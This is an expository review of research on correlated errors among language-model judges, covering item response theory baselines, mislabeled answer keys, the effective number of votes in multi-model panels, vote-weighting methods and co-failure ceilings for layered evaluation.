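In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how researchers measure excess similarity. Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study. Monoculture means that separately trained models behave too much alike, and judging how much is too much requires a baseline. CAPA's baseline adjusts for accuracy but treats all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues use a richer baseline from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing tests.

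Item response theory gives every test-taker a number for ability and every question a number for difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is two units higher it is 88%, and if two units lower, 12%. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of model to AI judges and human annotators. More detailed versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers estimate all the numbers together from the record of who got which question right. Given ability and difficulty, the theory treats each answer as independent of the others, so any remaining correlation between answers counts as excess.

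Suppose that half the questions in an exam have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4, and that two models both have ability 2. Each gets 88% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones right, or 50% overall. They are right or wrong together on 79% of the questions. Based on their accuracy alone, we would expect 50%, so their error consistency is 0.58. Once item response theory accounts for the difficulty of each question, there is no excess agreement, because the two models have nothing in common except the exam. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programmers.

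Jo and colleagues applied four baselines to the answers of 72 models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard: Kim and colleagues', Goel and colleagues', item response theory without difficulty, and item response theory with difficulty. The first three gave clearly positive correlations. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

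They re-examined how similar models are, but not whether similarity rises with accuracy. The invented exam suggests that difficulty could produce that rise too.

| Ability of both models | Accuracy | Error consistency from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.06 |

Below 50% accuracy, better models look more alike even though nothing connects them. Many of Goel and colleagues' 130 models are probably in that range on MMLU-Pro, since Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest, got only 51% on the questions used for the judges. Above 50%, similarity falls on the same exam. The exact shape of the curve depends on how the questions' difficulties are spread, but a high correlation between models that are right more than 90% of the time would need another explanation, or some questions that even the best models get wrong.

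Jo and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this objection. They prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however alike the models are, there is a baseline under which the models come out independent. One such baseline gives each model its own probability of success on each question, set to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong, which leaves no correlation to explain. When they allowed for more kinds of ability, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero. So finding no excess correlation under a flexible baseline is weak evidence that the models are independent.

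The estimate also depends on which models are in the data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, correlations between them looked like noise, although these models probably share designs and training data. The analysis treated any question that all of them missed as a hard question. The correlations became visible as the researchers added models from other companies. Similarly, 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, appeared uncorrelated until the comparison included other kinds of programs.

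Jo and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the HELM models are independent or so alike that their shared errors look like the effect of difficult questions. The result was clearer for the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two clusters that matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or family, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on that leaderboard, which is the one Goel and colleagues used.

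### Wrong answer keys

Item response theory treats a question with a wrong answer key as an extremely difficult one. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of strong models than of weak ones, as in the earlier example with 240 miskeyed questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this share in a test of 103 image-recognition models on 10,980 images. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors were on images whose labels a corrected dataset or two judges had flagged as wrong.

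Physics exams have similar faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading models' apparent errors and sorted them into real mistakes, correct answers that the grading program failed to recognise, and defective questions or solutions. The paper concludes that the leading benchmarks are nearly saturated, so scores have little room to improve.

Agreement among models can't settle which answer keys are wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer was the same option, but the key listed a different one. The paper treats these only as candidates for a wrong key because the models also share real errors, so someone who knows the subject has to check each case. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option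 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers among questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which a panel of four models was unanimous and, according to the answer key, wrong. It classified four of the six as real shared errors that came from a common convention or rule of thumb. In one, all four models gave the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. This could be seen as a mistake or as a flaw in the question, but all four models had made the same assumption about the unit.

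### What the objection changes for layered evaluation

A flaw that two evaluators both miss gets through even if their errors show no excess correlation under item response theory. To estimate how many flaws will pass, a developer should therefore use the raw correlation, provided the answer key is sound. The explanation for the correlation matters when the developer chooses a remedy.

| Why two evaluators miss the same item | Does a real flaw get through? | What is likely to help |
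|---|---|---|
| The item is hard for evaluators in general | Yes | A more capable evaluator, better tools, or an outside reference such as a specification |
| The evaluators share weights, training data or methods | Yes | An evaluator of different origin, including a person |
| The answer key is wrong | No, both evaluators were right | A corrected key |

Telling the first two rows apart requires evaluators from outside the group. If researchers estimate difficulty only from AI models' results, a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard item. Suppose every model approves a contract with a missing signature because none of them checks the last page. Item response theory would rate the contract as very difficult, yet any clerk would spot the problem. Comparing which items are hard for models with which are hard for people would be a better test than adding more models to the analysis.

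Even careful studies often cannot determine why models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models as judges that grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's stronger models. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training, unwritten conventions, an overly literal reading of the criteria, reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among the human raters, but its data are not sufficient to separate them.

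### Evidence from the models of 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* is the most direct recent test of whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its judges chose the better of two responses, and a choice counted as an error if it differed from the reference label. The paper used RewardBench, a general test for such judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety.

| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
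|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, error correlation rises with accuracy, as Goel and colleagues would predict. The three models in the last row come from three different companies, yet pairs of them were wrong together, on average, 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The paper's adjustment for item difficulty barely changed the average correlation between leading models, which went from 0.465 to 0.467.

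That adjustment is weak because the paper estimated difficulty from the small open models. The errors of a small model and a leading one correlate at only 0.07, so the small models' mistakes are almost useless for predicting which pairs are hard for the leading ones. Correcting for difficulty estimated this way could hardly have changed the result. Jo and colleagues warn about this dependence on the chosen population.

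Wrong labels could also account for much of the 0.56. If 19 of the 400 RewardBench pairs were mislabeled, and the three leading judges made independent mistakes on all the others, the correlation would still be about 0.57. Audits of other tests suggest that an error rate of under 5% would not be unusual. The paper checked for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But it ran this check on the small models, which are wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and a few bad labels matter far more for judges that are wrong on 8%.

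The paper also tested whether training models to judge preferences better makes their errors more alike. It trained three small models this way with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and their error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This training alone therefore does not explain why leading models err alike. The result does not contradict the effect of instruction tuning that Goel and colleagues found, because the judges here were already instruction-tuned.

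A task with no correct answer avoids the problem of wrong answer keys. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking with the passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes, and subtracted the overlap that sentence position and length would produce. The excess overlap was 0.040 between two readers and 0.093 between a typical pair of models. It was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. Larger models also agreed with each other more than small ones did, and the study could not separate the effects of size and date.

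Models that choose the same sentences don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but the study suggests one way their mistakes could become more similar. GPT-4o agreed with its own second answer at only 0.101, while GPT-5.4 agreed with its own at 0.272. Two noisy models cannot agree much even if they have the same underlying preferences, so some of the rise in agreement between models probably comes from newer models being more consistent. As an evaluator becomes more consistent, it makes fewer random errors, so blind spots make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

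Other studies from 2026 had mixed results. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were equally accurate, shared 27 of the 43 errors that either of them made (63%). Two weaker Qwen models shared 64%. The error correlations were about 0.75 for the stronger pair and 0.74 for the weaker pair, so overlap did not grow with capability. But Fable and Astra come from rival companies, while the Qwen models belong to the same family. Only two of the 483 passages were misclassified by all 44 models.

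Contrary to the trend, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found less similarity between its two best models than among its weaker ones. Across 62 tasks, the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This comparison relies on one pair of strong models, and the weaker models may look alike partly because they did badly on nearly everything.

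Models also make different mistakes when there are many ways to be wrong. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected the names of non-existent software packages that models recommended while writing code. On average, two models shared 22% of their invented names, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared 18%. This is less overlap than in multiple-choice tests but far more than chance would produce, since a package name can be almost any string of letters. For layered evaluation, it matters more whether a reviewer notices a false name that another model invented, and a reviewer can miss it even if it never invents the same name itself.

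If strong models do make similar mistakes, a weaker judge can be a better partner for a strong one than its accuracy suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models were wrong on about 11% of RewardBench pairs and the small open models on 34%. Given the average correlations, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of the pairs, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. Combining a leading model with a small one would therefore let slightly fewer errors through, but the two judges would disagree on about 35% of the pairs instead of 11%. Someone has to settle those disagreements, and if a person does it, automated review saves less work.

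## Nine judges from seven model families

An easy way to settle disagreements between two judges is to add more judges and follow the majority. Developers often build these panels with models from several companies, hoping that the models will make different mistakes and that the vote will cancel them out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The nine models come from seven companies, with two each from OpenAI and Meta.

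Most of the items were language-inference questions, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A woman is walking two dogs" leaves open whether she owns them, though some readers would assume she does. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets: MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the better of two explanations for a short sequence of events. Earlier researchers had collected labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each sample had equal numbers of items on which the 100 people mostly agreed, disagreed somewhat and disagreed a lot. The panel also judged 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

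On MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, and the majority vote of all nine reached 72.0%.

### How to count the votes

The effective number of votes measures how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Suppose each of k judges is wrong with the same probability, and let each judge have a variable that equals 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. These variables all have the same variance, σ². If every pair has error correlation φ, each pair's covariance is φσ².

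The variance of the judges' average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).**

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for sample surveys, where ten interviews in one household give a pollster less information than one interview in each of ten households.

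On MNLI, the average φ over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. As the number of judges grows with the same average correlation, this figure approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and the next four add only 0.22.

The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, but φ ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second method without this assumption gave 2.16 votes, so the simplification has little effect on the result here.

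The formula describes the spread of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, but the two are at least consistent for this panel. A majority of three independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. The panel's accuracy of 72.0% is between that and the 67.5% of one average judge, as one would expect from about two independent votes.

A larger panel of newer models did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on 1,000 items from each of the same three collections. The panel was worth only 1.97 independent votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. These counts imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. The increase fits the claim that stronger models make more similar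 mistakes, but Li and colleagues' panel also had up to five models from a single company, which may have raised the average.

### The gap to an independent panel

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had made independent mistakes. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, then recorded how often each judge gave each answer for each group and correct label. A simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those frequencies, independently of the others, and took the majority. The simulated judges have the same strengths and weaknesses as the real ones, but their errors are related only through the shared difficulty of the items in a group.

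| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap between real and simulated panel, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

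On the three inference sets, the real panel was 8 to 22 points less accurate than the simulated one. The gap was smaller on the sets where the judges did better, partly because a more accurate panel has less room to improve. On every set except MNLI, the best single judge beat the panel.

Kohli partly answers Jo and colleagues' objection about item difficulty by measuring difficulty from disagreement among people instead of from the models' own results. In one check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally difficult, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

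Three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty, though. With ten groups, the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explains rises from 6.8% to 13.5%, and on one dataset it reaches about a third. The rest must come from whatever the models have in common or from errors in the answer key.

### Unanimous verdicts

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected counts would have been about 29 and zero. Correlation therefore makes unanimity much more common and much less informative.

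On 29 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total, so 9.1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that this would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent.

If a developer accepted every unanimous verdict and sent the rest to a person, that person would have to review 681 of these 1,000 items. The panel's majority is wrong on 251 of those, so a careful reviewer would catch about 90% of its mistakes. The other 29 would pass unreviewed.

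### Changing the prompt, the sampling and the members

Kohli reran the nine judges on the MNLI items four times. One rerun reworded the question, and another listed the labels in reverse order. A third raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0 to 0.5. In the last, the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

| Condition | Average φ | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote |
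|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 0 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| New wording | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

The first three changes made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation, which Kohli attributes to similar reasoning amplifying shared errors. The panel's accuracy also fell by almost three points, whereas it should have risen if reasoning had raised the correlation by removing random slips and leaving only the blind spots.

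Each of these changes applied to all nine judges at once, so the results show that a different common prompt doesn't help, but not whether the judges would err more independently if each had its own prompt. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by replacing one judge at a time with the same model's answers to the question with its options reordered. In 37 of 91 cases, the overlap with the rest of the panel increased. In 86 of the 91, the judge's new answers were closer to the other judges' answers than they would have been after random changes of the same frequency. Li and colleagues could not rule out that some answers changed because the model was run again, not because the options were reordered.

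Kohli then cut the panel to the most accurate judge from each of the seven families. These seven judges supplied 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for a typical group of seven from the panel. The published error rates imply that the two judges dropped were GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Both had errors unusually different from the rest of the panel's, and removing either one alone also lowered the count. Because the cut removed these two weaker but distinctive judges, the result is little evidence about the value of having several families.

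Comparing same-family pairs with cross-family pairs is also difficult in this panel, because only two pairs share a family. Their φ values were 0.437 and 0.435, against an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family pairs and the others was larger, about 0.11.

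Removing one judge improved the majority vote's accuracy in six of nine cases. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often made the same mistakes as Claude and GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that a panel's membership matters more than its size.

Li and colleagues found similar results. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two, using the three inference sets and a set of online comments rated for toxicity. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, some exchange made the panel more accurate and its errors more varied. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points when they chose the exchange that most increased variety, and by 0.7 to 2.7 points when they chose the one that most increased accuracy. The exchanges chosen for variety replaced judges ranked between first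 and sixth with judges ranked 15th or lower. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

### Giving some votes more weight

If judges share mistakes, a smarter way of combining their votes might compensate. Kohli tried three methods.

1. Dawid–Skene estimation, which dates from 1979, needs no answer key. It guesses the correct answers from the votes, uses those guesses to estimate each judge's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.
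2. Accuracy weighting gives more say to judges that did well on other items with known answers.
3. Correlation weighting also uses known answers and gives less say to judges whose errors resemble the others'. It borrows the mathematics that investors use to spread risk across shares.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
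| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Correlation weighting closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Dawid–Skene can go wrong because it assumes that judges err independently, so when several judges share a mistake, it counts their agreement as independent evidence.

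Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 is too strong, because the formula reduces the pattern of errors to one average correlation, and the pattern may contain more information. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) try to use that information in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Their Ising model has a parameter for each judge's own tendency to vote yes and another, called a coupling, for each pair's tendency to vote yes together. Both can differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no.

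Suppose that judges B and C tend to agree when the true answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If judge A votes no and B and C vote yes, the majority vote is yes. But the agreement between B and C is evidence for no, and it can outweigh the count. In a more extreme example, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that counting votes can be useless however many judges take part. Every judge votes yes on half of the items whose true answer is yes and half of those whose true answer is no, so no single vote is informative. However, when the true answer is yes, most judges vote the same way, whether yes or no, and when it is no, they split roughly evenly. With a large panel, an evaluator who checks only whether the judges largely agree will be right almost every time.

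Real judges are less tidy, but the method improved accuracy on all three tasks in the paper. The panel had six judges, including two Claude models, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. A weighted vote that treats the judges as independent was 82% accurate at deciding whether a passage answers a question, while the method was 90% accurate. Accuracy also rose from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments and from 61% to 68% at spotting faulty summaries. The method learned the couplings from between 1,000 and 3,000 items without an answer key.

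These gains are much larger than any of Kohli's, though the tasks and judges differ. The published comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which was the hardest to beat in Kohli's study. The method also depends on the judges continuing to agree and disagree in the same patterns. A blind spot shared by all the judges would be hard to detect, because their votes on the affected items would look like votes on an ordinary item with the opposite answer.

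### When a different family helps

A judge's model family mattered a good deal more in a panel from Amazon. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used the panel to check labels on 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each description came with a claim such as "colour: silver", and a judge had to decide whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. Seven models from seven companies each judged every product with three different prompts, which made 21 judge configurations.

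The average error correlation (φ) was 0.36, so the 21 configurations amount to about 2.6 effective votes. φ was 0.53 for two configurations in the same family and 0.34 for two in different families. This 0.19 difference is about four times the one Kohli found on MNLI.

The word "family" means different things in the two studies. In Kohli's panel, a same-family pair is two different models from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, it is one model with two prompts, so the pair are strictly copies, and it isn't surprising that they share more mistakes than Kohli's pairs do. The 0.53 therefore directly measures how much a new prompt separates two copies, and it separates them only partly. This value implies about 1.5 effective votes for three copies with different prompts, compared with about 1.8 for three models from different families.

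| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three families, one prompt each | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven families, one prompt each | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven families, three prompts each | 21 | 95.2% |

Three judges from different model families beat three judges given different prompts by almost two points. This matches what Nogueira and colleagues found for models that write programs.

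Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat all its members, the best of which was right 92.1% of the time. Part of that lead comes from how Scarinci and colleagues built their answer key. The program that generated each description also gave it a label, which they accepted without review if the panel's majority agreed. This happened for 88.9% of the products, so on those the full panel was right by definition, and any judge that disagreed with the majority was counted as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this that about 2.4% of all accepted labels are wrong. Correcting for these errors lowers the panel's accuracy from 95.0% to about 93%. The correction could raise or lower the best single judge's accuracy, so the panel's true lead may be small.

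The expert rejected none of the 100 labels in that sample on which all 21 configurations agreed. With only 100 labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, well below the 9.1% in Kohli's study. Whether a product description mentions a silver finish is usually a clearer question than whether one sentence implies another, and unanimity is probably more trustworthy on clear questions.

At ICML 2026, Balasubramanian and colleagues presented further results with a larger pool of judges, including the average coupling for pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies. Coupling is the tendency of judges to vote together beyond what the true answer explains.

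| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pairs | Pairs from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Toxic comments | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Faulty summaries | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Models from the same company were more strongly coupled than models from different companies in eight of nine cases, though the poster calls the pattern consistent. The exception was the two DeepSeek models, which were slightly less coupled on summaries than models from different companies. The advantage of mixing companies is large for toxic comments and small for relevance. One explanation, which the poster doesn't test, might be that companies set their own policies on offensive language, while relevance depends more on general reading ability, which all the models learn from similar text.

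### A crowd majority as the answer key

All of Kohli's figures on the inference sets use the most popular label among 100 people as the correct answer. Many items have no clear answer, and at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If the judges read a sentence more carefully than the people did, or apply a stricter definition of "contradicts", they are all marked wrong on the same item.

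A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose two judges make independent mistakes on a two-option task and are each right 85% of the time, while the crowd's majority is wrong on a fifth of the items. Measured against the crowd, each judge would appear to be wrong 29% of the time, and the correlation between their apparent errors (φ) would be 0.38. That is close to what Kohli measured on MNLI, even though the judges' actual mistakes in this example are independent.

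The answer key may contribute to the result. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. In about half of these failures, the judges labeled the item a contradiction and the crowd did not. The prompt named the three labels without defining them, so the models may share a convention that differs from the crowd's.

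Errors in the answer key can't explain all of the correlation, though. On the 179 items with at least 80% agreement, where the majority should rarely be wrong, the panel still supplied only 2.67 effective votes, which implies an average φ of about 0.30. It supplied even fewer on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a crowd majority but may have some wrong labels of its own.

Li and colleagues compared the panel's split of votes with the crowd's, rather than choosing a single correct answer. If 60 people chose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, the target was 60–30–10. On this measure, their 32 judges reproduced the crowd's opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.7 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the crowd were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The panel is therefore worth about two to six and a half votes, depending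 on what counts as an error, which is at most a fifth of its actual size.

Kohli also reports that people supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models do. Kohli got this figure by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 on record and treating them as the votes of ten people, not by having one group work through all the items. Two such "people" can err together only because some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described for programmers. Colleagues who had the same training or followed the same office guidelines might make more of the same errors.

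The comparison also favours people because their majority answer counts as correct. If 70 of the 100 fall for a misleading sentence, the 30 who read it properly are marked wrong, as is every model that did. The data can therefore show a blind spot that most models share, but never one that most people share. People may well err more independently than models, but a fair test would need correct answers that came from neither group.

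### The case for juries

Kohli's results seem to conflict with an influential earlier finding. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. The panel was Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and the large judge was GPT-4. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and people judged the same answers. The table gives each judge's agreement with the people on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as error consistency.

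| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. But it beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and Haiku alone beat it on HotpotQA. Verga and colleagues compared the panel mainly with GPT-4 and published every judge's score, although Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying they compared it with the average single judge. The published scores are consistent with Kohli's finding that a panel does about as well as its best member, or somewhat worse.

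GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two texts. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's. Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 on that dataset came from GPT-4's prompt rather than voting.

The panel did better in a test that ranked whole models. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's ranking with one based on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website that shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the users' ranking, against 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

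Judges tend to favour their own outputs. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth. Each judge on a mixed panel favours a different model, so these biases partly cancel. On one set of questions, the differences between the panel's scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

A panel also helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. The best judge changed from task to task in both studies. In one, Command R did best on TriviaQA and Haiku on the other two sets. In the other, Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Finding the best judge for a new task requires items with trusted answers. Without them, a developer who picked one judge at random from Kohli's panel would get 67.5% of MNLI items right on average, compared with 72.0% for the majority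 vote. With a few hundred trusted answers, the developer could find a judge that matches or beats the panel and pay for one model instead of nine.

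## Questions that sixty-seven models all get wrong

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 inference items Kohli gave them, so choosing among their answers could not have produced a correct one. The share of items that every model gets wrong is called the co-failure rate, β. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Chen claims that β limits what a combination of models can achieve, and that it cannot be determined from the average pairwise error correlation, the number developers usually look at.

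### A ceiling for votes and routers

A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models. Routers, majority votes and weighted votes all return an answer that one of the models gave. The proof of the ceiling takes one line: where every model is wrong, every available answer is wrong, so whichever one the method returns is wrong too. Therefore

**accuracy ≤ 1 − β.**

To reach this ceiling, a method would have to pick a right answer whenever any model gave one. Researchers call such a method an oracle, because it would have to know the right answer already. In Chen's mathematics test, the best single model was right on 83.6% of questions and β was 5.2%. The ceiling was therefore 94.8%, so no router or vote could have improved on the best model by more than 11.2 points.

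In layered evaluation, the wrong answer is to call a flawed item sound. If every level does so, no rule that picks among their verdicts can reject the item. Unlike a router, layered evaluation can reach the ceiling without an oracle. If any level may reject an item, the evaluation stops every flaw that at least one level notices. As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, this rule also raises more false alarms on sound items.

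The proof covers only methods that return an answer some model gave. The paper's subtitle also mentions mixture-of-agents, in which one model merges the drafts of several others. The merging model can write an answer that appears in none of the drafts, so it may be right where they were all wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who reads another reviewer's reasoning may notice something that both missed at first. A developer whose evaluators discuss their work should therefore measure β on their verdicts after the discussion.

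### Three evaluators with the same pairwise statistics

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each miss half of all flaws, and the errors of every pair are independent (φ = 0). If all three were fully independent, they would all miss a flaw in 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of cases. But pairwise independence does not guarantee this, and Chen gives two other distributions with the same pairwise statistics. Both can arise when the flaws fall into four equally common kinds.

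| Kind of flaw | Who misses it, with a shared blind spot | Who misses it, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical | A, B and C | nobody |
| Legal | A only | A and B |
| Technical | B only | A and C |
| Factual | C only | B and C |

In both columns, each evaluator misses two of the four kinds of flaw, or half the flaws. Any two evaluators both miss exactly one kind, or 1/4 of the flaws, as independence predicts, so comparing pairs can't distinguish the columns. But with the shared blind spot, all three evaluators miss the same 1/4 of the flaws, and without it, no flaw is missed by all three.

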